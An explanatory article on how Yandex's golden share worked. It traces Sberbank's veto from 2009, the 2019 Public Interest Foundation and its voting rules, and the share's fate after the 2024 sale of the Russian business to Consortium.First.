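# Yandex's golden share: Sberbank, the Public Interest Foundation and state influence over the company's AI

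## Sberbank's golden share, 2009 to 2019

Yandex is Russia's largest internet company. Its founders launched the yandex.ru search engine in 1997. In 2018 the company handled 56.3% of Russian search traffic, against Google's 40.0%, and also ran a news aggregator, e-mail, online shopping and a taxi-hailing service. It later built the large language models (AI systems that generate text) YaLM-100B and YandexGPT. Until 2024 a Dutch company, Yandex N.V., owned the whole group. From 2009 to 2019 Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, held a single share in Yandex N.V. that let it stop anyone from building up a large stake.

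In 2007 the Dutch company Yandex N.V. replaced a Cypriot company as the parent of Yandex LLC, the main Russian operating company. One advantage was that a treaty between Russia and the Netherlands cut the Russian tax on dividends that Yandex LLC paid to its parent from 15% to 5%, according to Yandex's *Form 20-F* for 2018, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Yandex N.V. sold shares to international investors on the Nasdaq exchange in 2011. In April 2014 Vladimir Putin suggested that Yandex had partly registered abroad "not only for tax purposes, but for some other reasons", as d'Amora reported in *Yandex Seeks Putin's Ear With German Gref Board Appointment* (2014).

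Yandex had a foreign parent with foreign investors, but its two classes of ordinary shares prevented foreign investors from controlling it. Shareholders created the classes in 2008, giving each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten. Existing owners received Class B shares, which converted to Class A when sold to a new owner, so newcomers got a share of the profits but very little voting power. In 2009 financial institutions owned about 60% of the company and its managers and staff about 30%, and this group of founders and early backers controlled it. As the backers sold their shares, the founders' share of the votes grew. At the end of 2018 Class B shares made up under 12% of the ordinary shares but carried about 57% of the votes. Arkady Volozh, the co-founder and chief executive, had 48.4% of the votes with roughly a tenth of the shares.

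A golden share is a single share that carries special rights, usually a veto, regardless of its monetary value. The British government used golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatising, and Russia adopted the device by presidential decree in 1992. Yandex's Dutch documents call theirs the "priority share". The holder can block certain decisions but cannot initiate any, so the share is much weaker than a controlling stake, whose owner can appoint directors and pass resolutions. It also differs from a board seat, whose holder hears about the company's business and votes on it, but has one vote among several and under Dutch law must weigh the interests of the company and all its stakeholders. The state needs no share to impose a statute or a regulator's demand, which binds the company whoever owns it.

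### What the veto covered

Yandex announced on 23 September 2009 that Sberbank had bought the golden share for €1 (Yandex, 2009). The share gave the bank no influence over operating decisions, no seat on the board and no financial interest. Its "key right" was a veto over any person or group accumulating more than 25% of Yandex N.V.

Press accounts differed on what Sberbank's golden share allowed it to veto. *Sberbank Acquires Priority Share in Yandex*, in The Moscow Times, said the veto applied to the sale of more than 25% of the shares, and a company spokesman described a shareholder who builds up a large stake and then wants to sell it. In 2019, RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, still described a veto over sales. The Bell's October 2018 article, *State-owned Sberbank in bid to take controlling stake in Yandex*, said the veto covered both purchases and sales.

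The newspapers described the most common case correctly but misstated the rule in the articles of association that Yandex (2009) adopted that August. Under the articles, the golden shareholder had to agree before anyone, together with affiliates and anyone acting in concert, could come to hold more than 25% of the votes or 25% of the ordinary shares through a transfer or purchase. An investor with 24% who wanted another 2% therefore needed Sberbank's consent. An investor with 30% could sell the whole stake in ten parcels to ten unconnected buyers without consent. Selling it all to one buyer would require consent, but only because the buyer would then hold more than 25%.

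The golden share carried a second veto, which the company did not mention in its announcement. The board needed the golden shareholder's prior approval to transfer all or substantially all of the company's assets, including Yandex LLC. Internal reorganisations were exempt as long as wholly owned Russian companies kept running the business. Without this clause, a buyer could have avoided the ownership cap by buying the Russian business instead of shares in the Dutch parent company.

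A would-be buyer wrote to the board with the terms of the deal, his intentions, and the name of everyone who owned more than 5% of his company. The board had 15 business days to pass this to Sberbank with a recommendation. Sberbank then had 20 business days to answer, and silence counted as refusal. A purchase made without consent was void, the excess shares lost their votes and dividends, and the holder had to offer them to the board, which could find a buyer or sell them on the market. Enforcement therefore depended on the board as well as on Sberbank, because if the board did neither within three months, the restriction lapsed for that holder until he acquired more shares.

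Some holdings could grow past 25% without approval from Sberbank or anyone else, because the rule did not cover changes that came solely from the share structure, including the conversion of other people's Class B shares. If a founder kept his shares while early investors sold theirs, his voting power could rise well past the cap.

By 2018 Yandex had changed the process so that its board voted first, by simple majority, on any holding of 25% or more, and the request went to Sberbank only if the directors approved it. Under the 2009 text the board only advised, so Sberbank could have admitted a buyer the directors opposed. After the change, Sberbank could only block buyers the directors had already approved.

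The share otherwise carried only 100 votes at shareholder meetings, out of roughly three billion in 2009, and the same claim on profits as one ordinary share.

### Why Yandex wanted a state bank as guardian

Elena Ivashentseva, a Yandex director and a partner at the investment firm Baring Vostok, said the golden share's holder had to be government-controlled, public, and free of conflicts of interest in the internet or media. Sberbank, in which the central bank held over 60% of the voting shares, fitted best. Officially, the share was meant to prepare Yandex for a flotation by making changes of ownership transparent, and to stop any one group of investors from dominating the company.

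Journalists gave a more political but compatible account. In 2008 Kremlin officials had voiced concern that the foreign funds invested in Yandex would one day sell their stakes, and about who would buy them. The metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov held talks that year about buying into the company. The government was discussing a "national search engine", and President Dmitry Medvedev called foreign investment in search engines "a question of security". An official familiar with the deal told The Moscow Times that Sberbank would be a de facto representative of the state, able to keep foreigners from gaining control. The share was a small concession for Yandex. It ruled out a hostile takeover and reassured the government, and the founders continued to run the company.

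Only the board could nominate the golden share's holder, and any transfer needed the board's approval. But once Sberbank had the share, the company could not take it back. Any amendment affecting the golden shareholder's rights needed its consent. The three criteria used to choose Sberbank in 2009 were not in the articles, so the bank would keep its veto even if it stopped meeting them.

### Sberbank becomes a competitor

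In May 2014 shareholders elected Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive and a former economy minister, to the Yandex board as a non-executive director for three years. The seat did not come with the golden share. Yandex said it wanted Gref's expertise because it was facing "lobbying challenges" more and more often. Alexander Voloshin, a former head of the presidential staff, was already on the board, but an opposition deputy, Ilya Ponomaryov, told d'Amora that Voloshin's influence was no longer enough and that Gref was "very close to Vladimir Putin". His lobbying did not always succeed. In January 2014 he had written to Putin in defence of anonymous online payments, but by mid-May a new law had banned them for individuals. Gref was still a director five years later, so the head of the bank that held a veto over Yandex's ownership was also present when the board discussed strategy.

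By then the two companies were business partners. Sberbank had bought 75% of the payment service Yandex.Money in 2013, and in April 2018 Yandex announced that the bank had put 30 billion rubles (about $500 million) into Yandex.Market, an online shopping venture. In October 2018 The Bell reported, citing two sources close to the talks, that Sberbank was seeking up to 30% of Yandex, possibly with a veto over key decisions. According to the report, Gref's first deputy, Lev Khasis, led the bid, and Sberbank argued that it would shield Yandex from competitors and the state. The bank denied having made any approach. Yandex shares fell 9.4% on the report, a loss of more than $1 billion. The Moscow Times (2020) later stated as fact that Volozh had turned down an offer for a controlling stake.

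If the reports are right, the episode exposed a flaw in the golden share's design. A 30% stake would have exceeded the ownership cap and so required the golden shareholder's consent, but Sberbank was the golden shareholder, and nothing in the 2009 articles barred it from approving its own purchase. The board's separate vote and the voting power of Volozh and his colleagues could still stop the bank, but neither depended on the golden share.

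After the refusal, Sberbank took 46.5% of Rambler Group in 2019. Rambler owned news sites, a web portal and a search engine. Skvarsky reported in *Sberbank becomes major player in Russian media market by buying into Rambler* that Sberbank would control Rambler's board, with Khasis as its head. On 25 July 2019 Mail.ru Group (2019), which Yandex listed as its principal domestic competitor, announced a joint venture with Sberbank in taxis and food delivery, Yandex's two fastest-growing lines. The venture might be worth more than 100 billion rubles. A manager in the industry compared the deal to a declaration of war on Yandex, according to a report by The Bell cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russian Sberbank takes on Yandex by teaming up with Mail.ru*.

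By then Sberbank, which had been chosen for its neutrality, plainly failed the third criterion. Its position was defensible up to 2018, since a partner in payments and shopping has some interest in Yandex doing well, but it is hard to defend after the Rambler and Mail.ru deals. Sberbank now part-owned a rival search engine and a rival taxi service, and it could veto a large investor whose money might have helped Yandex compete with them. Its chief executive, Gref, also sat on Yandex's board, and in its annual report for 2018 Yandex named him as a director who might have to withdraw from some decisions. No report shows that Sberbank used its veto to help its own ventures.

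### The bill that forced a change

The government objected that foreigners together owned most of Yandex. Sberbank's veto could stop any one foreigner from acquiring more than 25%, but it could not stop thousands of foreign investors with small stakes from together holding a majority. Volozh's ten-vote shares left these investors with a minority of the votes, but those shares would convert to one-vote shares when he died. On the share counts of early 2019, his heirs would have held less than 9% of the votes, compared with his 48%. Prokopenko (2019) reported in *What's Behind Russia's New Offensive Against the Internet Economy?* that the Kremlin wanted Russian citizens to own Yandex, and that the government had already proposed moving 60% of the votes into a fund under Volozh and ten to twelve managers with Russian citizenship.

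On 26 July 2019, a day after the Mail.ru announcement, Anton Gorelkin, a deputy for the ruling party, United Russia, introduced a bill in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Debevoise's *Significant Informational Resources* (2019), a law firm's summary, describes how the bill would work. A government commission would designate important websites and programs, on the suggestion of the communications regulator Roskomnadzor. Foreigners could then own no more than 20% of the company behind each one, unless the commission allowed more. Votes above 20% would not count, and a company that failed to comply would lose the right to sell targeted advertising to Russian consumers, which provided much of Yandex's income. Under Yandex's 2009 articles, both of the golden shareholder's vetoes expired as soon as Russia put a legal limit on foreign ownership that applied to Yandex. If that clause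 was still in force, Gorelkin's bill would have ended Sberbank's power over the company.

Other deputies objected to Yandex's news rankings. In mid-August a report that the Duma might ban old cars rose to the top of Yandex's news page and stayed there after United Russia disowned the idea. Andrei Isayev, a United Russia deputy, saw a possible "element of foreign interference" in the ranking and, according to RFE/RL, discussed both the news page and the ownership bill with the speaker. A colleague called Elena Bunina, Yandex's general director, to ask her to change the algorithm. None of this pressure involved Sberbank's share, which gave the bank no say over Yandex's rankings.

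Who was behind the bill is less certain. Several of Prokopenko's sources named Sergei Kiriyenko, the presidential deputy chief of staff for domestic policy. Another source, a federal official, suspected Gref of trying to weaken a competitor. The timing fits the suspicion about Gref, but the bill would also have hurt Mail.ru, Sberbank's new partner. The Kremlin's involvement is better supported, because sources for the newspaper Vedomosti also said that Putin's staff had asked for the bill.

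Investors at first had reason to doubt that the bill would pass, because Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov called the draft "destructive" within days and Gorelkin offered to rework it. In October a Duma committee took up the bill with support from Roskomnadzor and the antimonopoly service, and on 11 October Yandex shares fell about 18% in Moscow. Zelensky (2019), in *Russian lawmakers’ talk of limiting foreign ownership in tech companies*, put the loss at about 100 billion rubles, or almost $1.6 billion. A week later the government endorsed the bill on condition that the limit on foreign ownership rose to 50% minus one voting share, according to a parliamentary source cited in Interfax's *Govt recommends restricting foreign participation in significant Internet resources*. The shares rose almost 9% on the next trading day.

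On 18 November Yandex published its own solution. Sberbank would give up the golden share, and a new Public Interest Foundation would receive it with wider powers. Sberbank confirmed that it would step back, and the next day it finalised its partnership with Mail.ru, with an option that could give it 20% of that company. Vedomosti reported that the government had helped to draw up the Yandex plan. Yandex's shares rose 7% on the morning of the announcement, to above their level before the October crash (Cordell 2019, *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*). Gorelkin called the plan a "win-win" and withdrew his bill for revision, but he said he still thought it necessary and was confident that the Duma would eventually pass it.

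## The Public Interest Foundation: its powers, its votes and its ties to the state

Yandex N.V. called two shareholder meetings for 20 December 2019 to vote on its plan, one for all shareholders and one for holders of the one-vote Class A shares, who had to agree separately. Shareholders approved the plan that day, according to Yandex's *Press Releases*. The company set up the Foundation in 2020 in a special administrative region in Kaliningrad, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. The model was the Dutch stichting, a legal body without owners that companies use to separate ownership from control and to fend off takeovers, as bne IntelliNews explains in *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*.

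The Foundation received Sberbank's golden share in Yandex N.V. and 0.001% of Yandex LLC, a stake with a face value of 166.05 rubles. Neither was worth anything as an investment, but the golden share carried vetoes and board seats, and the stake in Yandex LLC allowed the Foundation to temporarily replace that company's head. The Public Interest Foundation's *Charter* defines its purpose as preserving the continuity and promoting the success of Yandex's business, in a clause that does not mention the state.

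### What the golden share now covered

The ownership cap fell from 25% to 10%. Yandex's board still voted first on any would-be buyer, and the veto over a sale of the business remained. The transfer removed the flaw that Sberbank's reported bid had exposed, because a 30% offer from Sberbank would now go to a body on which the bank had no seat.

The Foundation gained a new right to nominate two of Yandex N.V.'s twelve directors, known as the Designated Directors, and shareholders could not reject its nominees without consequences. One of the two sat on the committee that nominates directors, where he could veto candidates for four more seats if the Foundation's board approved. In its annual report for 2020, Yandex warned investors that the directors in those four seats and the two Designated Directors, together half the board, might deadlock it on matters such as the budget. But the Foundation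 could only refuse candidates for the four seats, so it had no sure way of filling them with allies.

The Designated Directors also sat with the chief executive on a new Public Interest Committee. Yandex (2019) listed its four subjects in the announcement, and Yandex's *Public Interest Committee Charter* (2019) spells out the first three in more detail:

- transfers of material intellectual property, such as software, databases and know-how, to foreigners outside the group;
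- direct access for foreigners to Russian users' personal data, or to large data sets that are not anonymised, except as Yandex's data policies allow;
- any change to those data policies;
- agreements with foreign states or intergovernmental organisations.

Whether a company counted as foreign depended broadly on who controlled it rather than where it was based, so a Cypriot company controlled by a Russian citizen was not foreign. The rule was stricter for intellectual property that Yandex LLC owned, since even a transfer to its Dutch parent needed approval. Transfers in the ordinary course of business were exempt.

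The committee could act only by unanimous consent, and the board could not decide on any of the four subjects until it had the committee's recommendation. To reject a recommendation, the board needed a special majority that either included both Designated Directors or had the Foundation's approval. If the committee did not act within ten business days, the board could proceed, but only with the Foundation's approval. A single Designated Director could therefore send a question to the Foundation by withholding his consent. The chief executive could do the same, but the board and the Foundation could together overrule him.

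These powers could only be used to block actions. The two Designated Directors could not order Yandex to sell software or open its data to anyone, because the committee could not recommend anything without the chief executive. The rules on access to data did not apply to the Russian authorities, who did not need them because Russian law already required Yandex to store a broad range of user data for some services and hand it over on request.

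### Replacing the head of Yandex LLC

The Foundation's most drastic power was to temporarily replace the general director of Yandex LLC, who in 2019 was Bunina, on two grounds. It could not remove Volozh, the chief executive of the Dutch parent.

A Special Corporate Situation was a breach of the new governance rules, and the Foundation's charter lists seven kinds. The Yandex N.V. board could cause one by failing to form the Public Interest Committee, by dissolving it, or by leaving the Designated Directors off the nominating committee. Shareholders could cause one by rejecting a Foundation nominee, by removing a Designated Director without the Foundation's consent, or by filling certain other board seats with people the nominating committee had not recommended. The seventh was a decision by Yandex LLC on one of the four subjects without the required approval.

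Yandex had time to correct any of these after the Foundation gave notice. The board had until its next ordinary meeting, and at most four months, to restore a missing committee or committee seat. The limit was 60 days for a rejected or dismissed Designated Director and for an unauthorised transaction. An irregular appointment could stand until the next annual shareholder meeting held at least 90 days after the notice. Yandex could correct an unauthorised transaction by obtaining approval late, cancelling the deal, or persuading a court to accept a claim against it, and an unauthorised change to a data policy by restoring the old text.

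A Special Situation was defined much more vaguely. The charter required only a violation that related to "matters of the national security of the Russian Federation". The Foundation set the deadline for ending the violation and could allow as little as seven calendar days. Yandex told investors that the term had no definition. After talks with "the relevant authorities", the company understood it to mean conduct materially adverse to national security, but conceded that the Foundation might read it more broadly. The Foundation could declare further Special Situations, but not over the same violation.

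To act on either ground, the Foundation's board had to meet in person, with a notary to certify the decision. Members could not take part by video link or vote by post. University members could give each other notarised proxies, so two of them could cast all five university votes, but all other members had to attend themselves. Any university member could call the meeting. Yandex's members could not prevent it by staying away, because a second meeting, held within two business days, needed none of them for a quorum. A university member would then cast the Foundation's vote at the meeting of Yandex LLC's owners.

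Meduza's *So we aren’t shaken* (2019) cites a report by the news outlet RBC that the dismissed head had to return once the problem was fixed. After an unauthorised transaction, the crisis also ended automatically if the interim head failed to fix the problem within 60 days of taking office. The Foundation's charter sets no such limit for a Special Situation.

### Eleven members and their votes

The Foundation's board had eleven members. Yandex's chief executive held one seat and chose two other Yandex managers as members. Five universities nominated one member each: Moscow State University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the Higher School of Economics, ITMO University and St Petersburg State University. The last three seats belonged to the Skolkovo business school, a fund that supports Moscow's School No. 57, and the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, which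 is the main business lobby. The charter calls these three "expert institutions".

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Let a buyer exceed the ownership cap | All five universities, plus one Yandex or expert member |
| Approve one of the four subjects when the committee has not | All five universities, plus one Yandex or expert member |
| Nominate a Designated Director | Five university votes, plus one other vote |
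| Replace the head of Yandex LLC in a Special Corporate Situation | All five universities, plus one Yandex or expert member |
| Replace the head of Yandex LLC in a Special Situation | All five universities, plus two Yandex or expert members |
| Set the Foundation's budget or elect its executive director | Two of the three Yandex members |
| Amend the charter | All eleven members, plus the consent of Yandex N.V. |

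Approving a large buyer and removing the head of Yandex LLC both required the votes of all five universities. Any one university could therefore prevent a removal, or block a purchase that Yandex's directors and the other ten members wanted. The state needed influence over one university to stop a sale, but it needed all five and two more votes to remove the head of Yandex LLC on national security grounds.

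Yandex's three members could not block a removal by themselves, because the universities could get the extra votes they needed from the expert members. To block one, Yandex needed at least two of the three expert members on its side in a Special Situation, and all three in a Special Corporate Situation. Yandex N.V. appointed the first board. After that, a new expert member needed the approval of at least two Yandex members and two university members, which gave Yandex some say over who the experts were. The universities could replace their own representatives at any time by written notice, with immediate effect and without anyone's approval, so a professor who voted against his university's wishes might be replaced before the next vote.

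Yandex kept control of the Foundation's administration. On budgets, pay and the choice of executive director, each Yandex board member had five votes and each other member had one. The executive director had to be one of the three Yandex members, and only Yandex companies could fund the Foundation. The Foundation could not sell the golden share. If it closed, the share went back to Yandex N.V., but closing it voluntarily required a unanimous board vote, so Yandex could not take the share back by itself.

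Under the Foundation's charter, if Russian citizens, the Russian state and companies they controlled ever held less than 50% plus one of the votes in Yandex N.V., Yandex would lose a board seat and the Higher School of Economics would gain a second one, giving the universities a majority of six. The government had wanted the same threshold in Gorelkin's bill. Unlike the bill, the charter did not restrict foreign shareholders' votes.

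The thresholds stayed at five university votes, so with six members the universities could reach them even if one member voted against. Four of the universities would therefore lose the power to block a decision alone, and only the Higher School of Economics, with two votes, would keep it. The six university members could also nominate Designated Directors on their own, because the extra vote needed for a nomination could come from any member.

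This outcome was not imminent in early 2021. Volozh controlled 45.48% of the votes, so other Russian holders had to supply less than 5% for a Russian majority. The charter counted his Cayman Islands family trust as Russian. Under the restructuring, if he died, his ten-vote shares in the trust would keep their votes for two more years, during which the trustee had to vote as the Yandex N.V. board recommended. The shares would then convert to one vote each, and the Russian majority would be in doubt. Volozh also agreed not to sell 95% of these shares for two years.

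### Who the members were

On paper, the charter kept officials out. University and expert members could not work for a state corporation or a state-controlled company. They also could not hold public office, work for a government body or sit on a party's governing bodies, or have done any of these in the previous two calendar years. The charter also barred anyone with recent business ties to a competitor of Yandex, which ruled out the conflict of interest that had made Sberbank unsuitable. Members had to fill in a questionnaire every year. If Yandex N.V. challenged a member's eligibility and the member objected, the company could appoint an auditing firm to decide.

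But all five universities were federal state institutions, and the bar on employees of state companies did not cover staff of state universities. Vedomosti also reported that the presidential administration would choose the academic members, which would damage their independence more. According to Meduza's summary of the report, Yandex had negotiated the whole structure in detail with Putin's staff and much preferred scholars to representatives of state corporations because scholars had no business interests. If the Kremlin did pick all five, the rule requiring them to agree was a weak safeguard. The universities had their own reasons to value Yandex, which ran a computer science faculty with the Higher School of Economics, had a joint laboratory with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and worked with the other three.

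The Foundation's first members included people with close ties to the Kremlin. The Bell's *Putin election campaign chief given role in Yandex management* reported in 2020 that Yelena Shmeleva would head the Foundation. She had been co-head of Putin's 2018 election campaign and ran the fund behind Sirius, a centre for gifted children that Putin had conceived. Putin chaired the fund's board and had interviewed her for the job of running it. Another member was Alexander Dyukov, whom The Bell described as chairman of the board of the state-owned oil company Gazprom Neft. The article also named Volozh, Alexander Shokhin, who led the business lobby, and Andrei Sharonov, who led Skolkovo. Because Bunina was the executive director, Shmeleva must have chaired the board. Under the charter, the chair ran meetings and counted votes but had no casting vote.

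The Bell did not report which institutions had nominated Shmeleva and Dyukov. The charter reserved three seats for Yandex's managers, and Shokhin and Sharonov presumably represented the organisations they led. That leaves the five university seats and the School No. 57 seat for Shmeleva and Dyukov, so at least one of them represented a state university. Judging by her career, Shmeleva's most likely nominator is St Petersburg State University, where she had headed the journalism department from 2007 to 2011, according to Russian International Olympic University's *Elena Shmeleva*.

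Shmeleva could satisfy the eligibility rules despite her role in a presidential campaign, because the rules covered only jobs and offices. She had worked in United Russia's central apparatus in 2006 and 2007, well outside the two-year limit. Dyukov's eligibility is harder to explain. The rules would admit an outside chairman of a state company's board but exclude a salaried executive. The charter allowed an exception for expert members whom both Yandex and the universities accepted, but none for university members.

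The rules may also have changed before the Foundation was registered. The charter that Yandex published in November 2019 was a draft, with blanks for the date and number of the founding resolution. Yandex's *Report of Foreign Private Issuer* (2019), the filing it came with, labels it a "form" and a convenience translation from Russian. The annual report for 2020 repeats the requirement of seven votes for a Special Situation, so that threshold appears to have survived, but it is unclear from that report whether the eligibility rules did too.

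The first Designated Directors were Alexey Komissarov, a vice-rector of the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, and Alexei Yakovitsky, chief executive of VTB Capital, the investment arm of a state-owned bank. The charter's bar on employees of state companies would have kept Yakovitsky off the Foundation's board, but it did not cover the Foundation's nominees to the board of Yandex N.V. Yandex had both names in November 2019, and its *Board of Directors* dates Yakovitsky's seat from that year, before the Foundation existed. The Foundation's eleven members therefore cannot have chosen him, but they could instruct a Designated Director to resign.

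### A settlement or a truce

Yandex's chairman, John Boynton, defended the plan as a balance between "the concerns of public authorities in our core market" and the interests of shareholders, employees and users. ITMO University reported that Volozh told staff the company had outgrown the first golden share and called the Foundation "golden share 2.0". He wanted a structure that would last for many years, "so we aren't shaken by external events". Sources at Yandex told Vedomosti that the plan removed the main political risks of a limit on foreign shareholders and would sharply reduce pressure from the state.

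Nine days after the announcement, the political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya disagreed in The Moscow Times. She pointed out that Komissarov was a close ally of Kiriyenko and ran two of his personal projects. Several sources had named Kiriyenko, a Kremlin official, as the force behind the ownership bill. In her view, Yandex now depended on the presidential administration rather than Gref for its security, and the new arrangement was too vulnerable to end the pressure on the company.

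Stanovaya was right about where the influence had gone, but her image of the keys suggests more control than the charter gave. The Kremlin's allies could easily block a sale, but they needed seven votes to remove a manager and could not run the company. Later events matched her prediction better than Volozh's hopes. In December 2020 the Duma received a bill to limit foreign ownership of audiovisual services to 20%, which might have forced Yandex to restructure its film service, KinoPoisk. By then Yandex had obtained an encryption licence for its cloud business, which brought the whole company under Russia's law on strategic enterprises. In some cases, a foreign investor who wanted more than 25% of the votes now needed approval from the Russian authorities as well as the Foundation.

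## The golden share after the 2024 sale of Yandex's Russian business

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it difficult for Yandex N.V. to keep owning its Russian business. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares that month. Western governments did not sanction the group, but its auditor resigned over "compliance concerns" and some banks and suppliers became reluctant to work with it, according to Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024). The Russian government made it harder for companies from "unfriendly" countries, including the Netherlands, to manage businesses in Russia. Yandex's board concluded that some of its AI businesses could not expand abroad as part of a group centred on Russia.

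In November 2022 Yandex announced that it was reviewing its ownership. By one account, Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, agreed with Putin on the plan to divide the company. The account is plausible because the sale that followed legally required Putin's consent. Yandex's group included a bank, and a presidential decree of August 2022 barred even indirect transfers of the bank's shares without his approval.

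### The sale

On 4 February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell its Russian business and some international operations for 475 billion rubles, or about $5.2 billion. These businesses had brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue in the first nine months of 2023. The stock market had recently valued the whole group at about 918 billion rubles. The price was low because a Russian government commission required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept at least 50% less than "fair value".

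The buyer was Consortium.First, a Russian investment fund with five members, none of which had a controlling stake.

| Member | Owner | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| FMP | Senior managers of the Russian business, up to 50 people | 35% |
| Infinity Management | Alexander Chachava, a venture capital investor | 25% |
| Argonaut | Lukoil, an oil company | 15% |
| IT.Elaboration | Pavel Prass, owner of the securities depositary Infinitum | 15% |
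| Meridian-Servis | Alexander Ryazanov, an investor formerly in oil and gas | 10% |

The fund was to pay the equivalent of at least 230 billion rubles in cash, in Chinese yuan, outside Russia. It would pay the rest partly or wholly in Yandex N.V. Class A shares, up to 176 million. The fund was collecting these shares from investors who held them through Russian depositaries, in return for cash or shares in the new Russian parent company. The deal therefore also ended the holdings of many shareholders in Russia in the Dutch company.

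The fund was to buy the Russian parent company in two stages, first about 68% and then the remainder within about seven weeks. It became the majority owner in May 2024, and the restructuring was complete by July, according to Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026). The Russian parent company's shares began trading in Moscow on 24 July.

### The Foundation's consent and the end of the old share

The golden share carried a veto over a sale of the business, so Yandex N.V. needed the Foundation's approval. It also needed a majority at each of two shareholder meetings on 7 March 2024. The Foundation also had to approve new articles of association that abolished its own rights in the Dutch company. In February, Yandex told shareholders that it understood the Foundation would support both proposals.

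The state could have stopped the sale without the Foundation. Besides Putin's consent, the contract required approval from the government commission, the central bank and the antimonopoly service. The Foundation's veto mattered more for securing its rights in the Russian company, because the Foundation could have refused to give up its rights in the Dutch company unless it received similar ones. There is no evidence that it had to threaten to do so.

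Yandex N.V. planned to take back the golden share without payment and then cancel it. Its circular described the 2019 safeguards as "obsolete and unnecessary" for a company that no longer had ties to Russia. On 30 September 2025, all 251.8 million outstanding shares of the company, now called Nebius Group, were Class A or Class B, according to Nebius' *For shareholders*, so the old golden share was no longer in issue. Volozh's family trust had 55% of the votes, and the Foundation no longer had a say in who could buy a large stake.

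### The Foundation's new share

The Foundation kept a golden share in the Russian business, Interfax reported. The new golden share is the type A preferred share in the Russian parent company. Under the company's March 2024 charter, the holder appoints two directors, and anyone seeking a stake above 10% must first get the holder's consent. Shares held above that limit without consent carry no votes or dividends.

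The government's concern about foreign influence, which had led to the 2019 safeguards, lost most of its basis when a Russian fund bought the business. The Foundation kept its veto anyway and can now use it mainly against Russian buyers.

| | Yandex N.V. from 2019 | Russian parent company from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | 10% | 10% |
| Directors chosen by the Foundation | Two of twelve | Two of ten |
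| How they join the board | The Foundation nominates them and shareholders vote | The Foundation appoints them |
| Other board seats | A Designated Director could veto candidates for four seats | Ordinary shareholders elect six directors and the Managers' Fund appoints two |
| Public Interest Committee | Yes | Not among the four standing committees in 2025 |

Shareholders no longer vote on the Foundation's candidates, which gives it more control over its two board seats. It has less influence over the rest of the board than before, because only holders of ordinary shares vote on the six elected directors, and the Foundation's two appointees can be outvoted.

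It is unclear whether the Foundation kept its small stake in Yandex LLC, which gave it the power to temporarily replace that company's head. If it did, the power would now affect a more senior person than in 2019, because Artem Savinovsky runs both Yandex LLC and the Russian parent company. The Foundation might be able to remove him as head of Yandex LLC, but the managers have their own protection for his post at the parent company.

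### The Managers' Fund

The March 2024 charter also created a type B share for the Managers' Fund, which represents Yandex's management and is separate from FMP, the company through which managers invested in the purchase. For a limited period, the share lets the fund appoint two directors, nominate the chief executive and veto the chief executive's early dismissal.

In August 2024 the board created another special share, type G, for the Managers' Fund. According to the terms of issue, Yandex's *Решение о выпуске акций* (2024), it too carries the right to nominate candidates for chief executive and to veto a chief executive's early dismissal. It also has only 100 votes at shareholder meetings, compared with roughly 381 million for the ordinary shares.

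The special rights of the type G share end four years after the Managers' Fund received its type B share. If the fund received that share when the sale closed in 2024, the rights will expire in 2028. After that, the type G share will carry only a claim on the company's assets in a liquidation.

The Managers' Fund cannot sell these powers, because the type G share loses its votes and special rights while anyone else holds it. If the Managers' Fund does not get the share back within a year, the company can buy it for its face value of 40 kopecks or convert it into an ordinary share.

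While these rights last, neither the Foundation nor the ordinary shareholders can remove the parent company's chief executive early without the managers' agreement. The 2019 arrangement gave management no such veto. Volozh's position then depended on his ten-vote shares, and the managers who stayed in Russia had nothing comparable.

### Later versions of the charter

Shareholders approved new versions of the charter in July 2024 and April 2025. According to Yandex's *Описание изменений в устав МКПАО «ЯНДЕКС»* (2025), the 2025 version updated the company's share capital and adopted new legal rules on shareholder meetings. It also removed temporary provisions about Yandex N.V., such as those governing board membership while the Dutch company controlled at least half the votes. Yandex told shareholders that none of the changes restricted their rights.

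The annual report for 2025 still describes the type A and type B holders' right to appoint two directors each. The charter was not on the agenda at the annual meeting in April 2026, according to a voting notice distributed by the Russian bank Uralsib (2026).

### Who needs the Foundation's consent

The March 2024 charter exempted shares bought from Yandex N.V. from the ownership cap. Without the exemption, Consortium.First would have needed the type A holder's consent to buy its 68%, although the Foundation, as holder of the old golden share, had already approved the sale. In 2025 Yandex removed charter provisions on Yandex N.V., but it did not specify whether the exemption was among them. By then Yandex N.V. had no shares left to sell, so no new buyer could have used the exemption.

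The fund's members had agreed not to sell their interests for a year after the first stage of the sale, with limited exceptions. That period ended in May 2025, and in July the fund finished transferring its shares to its members. This replaced one very large shareholder with several smaller ones, some of whose stakes still exceeded the cap.

Chachava's reported stake gives a rough idea of the size of each member's stake. He owned a quarter of the fund and later reportedly held 19.69% of the Russian parent company. If that was exactly a quarter of the fund's holding, the fund had owned about 79% of the parent company. The managers' company would then have received about 28%, Lukoil's fund and Prass's company about 12% each, and Ryazanov's company about 8%. On these figures, every member except Ryazanov's company would have started with more than 10% of the parent company.

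These members received their shares from the fund, which had bought them from Yandex N.V. Each member above the cap needed the Foundation's consent unless the exemption for the fund's purchase passed to them with the shares. In February 2026 Yandex counted all its ordinary shares as voting shares, except those set aside for staff incentives. This suggests that the large holders had either an exemption or the Foundation's consent.

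If Chachava had neither, he would lose the votes and dividends on the 9.69% of the company that he held above the cap, or about 38 million shares. Yandex paid dividends of 160 rubles a share in 2025, so at that rate he would lose about 6 billion rubles a year.

In November 2026 Chachava left the board after EU sanctions. His departure did not require the Foundation's consent, because the cap applies to shares, not board seats. Anyone who bought his whole 19.69% stake would need consent, since the seller would be Chachava and not Yandex N.V. But Chachava could sell half the stake to each of two unconnected buyers, who would hold about 9.85% each and need no consent if they owned no other shares.

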